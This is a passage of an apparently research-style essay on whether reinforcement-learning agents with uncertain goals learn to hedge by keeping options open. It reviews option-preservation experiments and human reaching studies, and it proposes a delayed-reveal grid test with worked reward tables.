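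*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) concludes that an agent still learning its reward function should start on plans that will have large effects, and pause for more information only when its next action would destroy valuable options.

#### Training may not find the hedge

Learning to hedge can fail for the same reason as learning to read a sign. Waiting two steps for the announcement is worthwhile only if the agent then picks the right door more than 70% of the time, which an untrained agent doesn't do.

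The experiment in the 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues does not test whether training on hidden goals produces hedging. They trained agents in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. In the other, it had to avoid bumping into a pedestrian. Some agents received only the reward for reaching the goal. Others also received a penalty for changing how well they could pursue 20 randomly generated goals.

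The researchers then calculated how well each agent would do if it learned a new goal at step 10. Over 1,000 random goals, the penalized agent did better in 78% of cases in the crate world and 49% in the pedestrian world. This is evidence that penalizing an agent for losing options can sometimes preserve them. It gives little evidence about whether uncertainty in training would teach an agent to preserve them without the penalty.

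### Hedging or a standing drive?

A Bayes-optimal agent stops hedging when it knows its goal or can't learn any more about it. An agent with a constant drive to keep its options open would keep hedging in both cases. The two agents may behave identically throughout training if each always starts uncertain about its goal and always learns it before having to commit.

Training could therefore produce a habit that persists after the uncertainty is gone. Gopher, for example, learned to probe by asking questions and kept asking redundant ones when there was nothing left to find out. But some of Lange and Sprekeler's agents stopped searching for larger rewards near the end of their lifetimes, when searching was no longer worthwhile. Networks can evidently learn to stop an exploratory behavior, though neither result concerns hedging.

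No published experiment appears to vary when a trained agent learns its hidden goal and measure where it waits. Kuo and colleagues' cart had an incentive to stay near the middle of its track, but they reported its returns rather than its positions. Experiments on human reaching come much closer to this test.

### What people do when the target is uncertain

People who have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct often aim between them. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) proposed that this is a good strategy when the two targets call for similar movements. Many researchers had explained it as an accident of the brain preparing a movement to each target and blending the two.

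Ten people learned to start reaching for a target on the last of four tones. In 30% of trials, the target jumped 45°, 90° or 135° around a circle between 150 and 550 milliseconds before that tone, which left people briefly uncertain where it was. After a 45° jump, the initial direction of the reach shifted gradually from the old target to the new one as people had more time to react. After a 135° jump, it switched abruptly, and few reaches started in a direction between the two targets.

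Another experiment kept the jump at 45° but placed virtual barriers between the targets and penalized people for hitting them. Intermediate reaches became much rarer, although people should have found them hard to avoid if the brain blended movements automatically. Haith and colleagues also built a model that chooses the best movement given a changing belief about the target. It reproduced the gradual and abrupt switches, but it wrongly predicted that people would finish adjusting to large jumps sooner than to small ones. To fix this, the researchers had to add a larger penalty for missing the original target.

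In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals* (Wong and Haith, 2017), sixteen people reached toward two possible targets 20 centimeters away, and the correct one lit up only after the hand had moved 4 centimeters. They had to move slowly in some blocks of trials and quickly in others. A slow reach leaves time to turn toward the correct target, but a fast one may not.

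| Hand speed when the target lit up | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target | Share of reaches aimed between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 meters per second | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.4–0.5 meters per second | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |

People mostly used whichever strategy worked better at that speed. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment that gave ten other people much less time to prepare. But three people in the first experiment never hedged by aiming between the targets. *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success* links such differences to people's appetite for risk and reward.

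Wong and Haith also found a bias that may come from habit. When only one target appeared, slow reaches still leaned slightly toward the middle of the range of possible targets. The bias developed with experience of the task and almost disappeared in fast reaches. However, the three people who never aimed between two targets also showed it, so practicing intermediate reaches can't be its only cause.

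### A delayed-reveal test for trained agents

A similar test for a trained agent could use a longer version of the line. The agent starts at −10, with equally likely goals at −20 and +20, and can move one unit per step. It earns a reward for reaching the right goal by step 30. The reward starts at 1 and shrinks by 1% with each step. An input shows the goal at step $T$, which varies from episode to episode, and the agent receives the value of $T$ at the start. The best policy is easy to calculate:

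| When the agent learns the goal | Best move until then | Position at that step | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | None needed | −10 | 0.82 |
| Step 5 | Right | −5 | 0.78 |
| Step 10 | Right | 0 | 0.74 |
| Step 11 or later | Left | −20 | 0.45 |
| Never | Left | – | 0.45 |

If the answer comes at step 11 instead of step 10, the best direction reverses. The agent can no longer keep both goals reachable before the deadline, so it should gamble on the nearer one. Extending the deadline to step 35 makes an answer worth waiting for until step 15 instead of step 10. The later deadline gives the agent more time to turn, just as slowing down the reaches does for humans.

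The experimenter should record the agent's position at every step as well as its return. Agents that work in different ways would then be easy to tell apart:

| Agent | Answer at step 10 | No answer | Told at the start that the goal is −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Right | Left | Left |
| Draws one goal and pursues it | Right in half of episodes | Right in half of episodes | Left |
| Averages its actions for the two goals | Stays at −10 | Stays at −10 | Left |
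| Has a standing drive toward the middle | Right | Right | Right |

Changing the odds of each goal would test whether the agent hedges less as it becomes more certain of the goal. With the answer due at step 10, going to the middle earns 0.74, while going left earns 0.90 times the probability that the goal is −20. The agent should switch from right to left when that probability passes about 82%.

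An experimenter could test for a habit by training two groups of agents. The first group would always have to wait to learn the goal, while the second would know it from the start in a tenth of its episodes. Both would then take the test in the last column. If agents in the first group went right, training on uncertain goals would have produced a habit that carried over to a new situation, and if agents in the second group also went right, the habit would have persisted despite direct training against it.

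A small habit, such as taking one unnecessary step to the right, could plausibly survive training because removing it would barely improve the average return. The extra step delays arrival at −20 by two steps and lowers the reward by about 0.018. Only one in twenty of the second group's training episodes would combine early knowledge of the goal with a goal at −20, so the habit would reduce the average return by less than 0.001.
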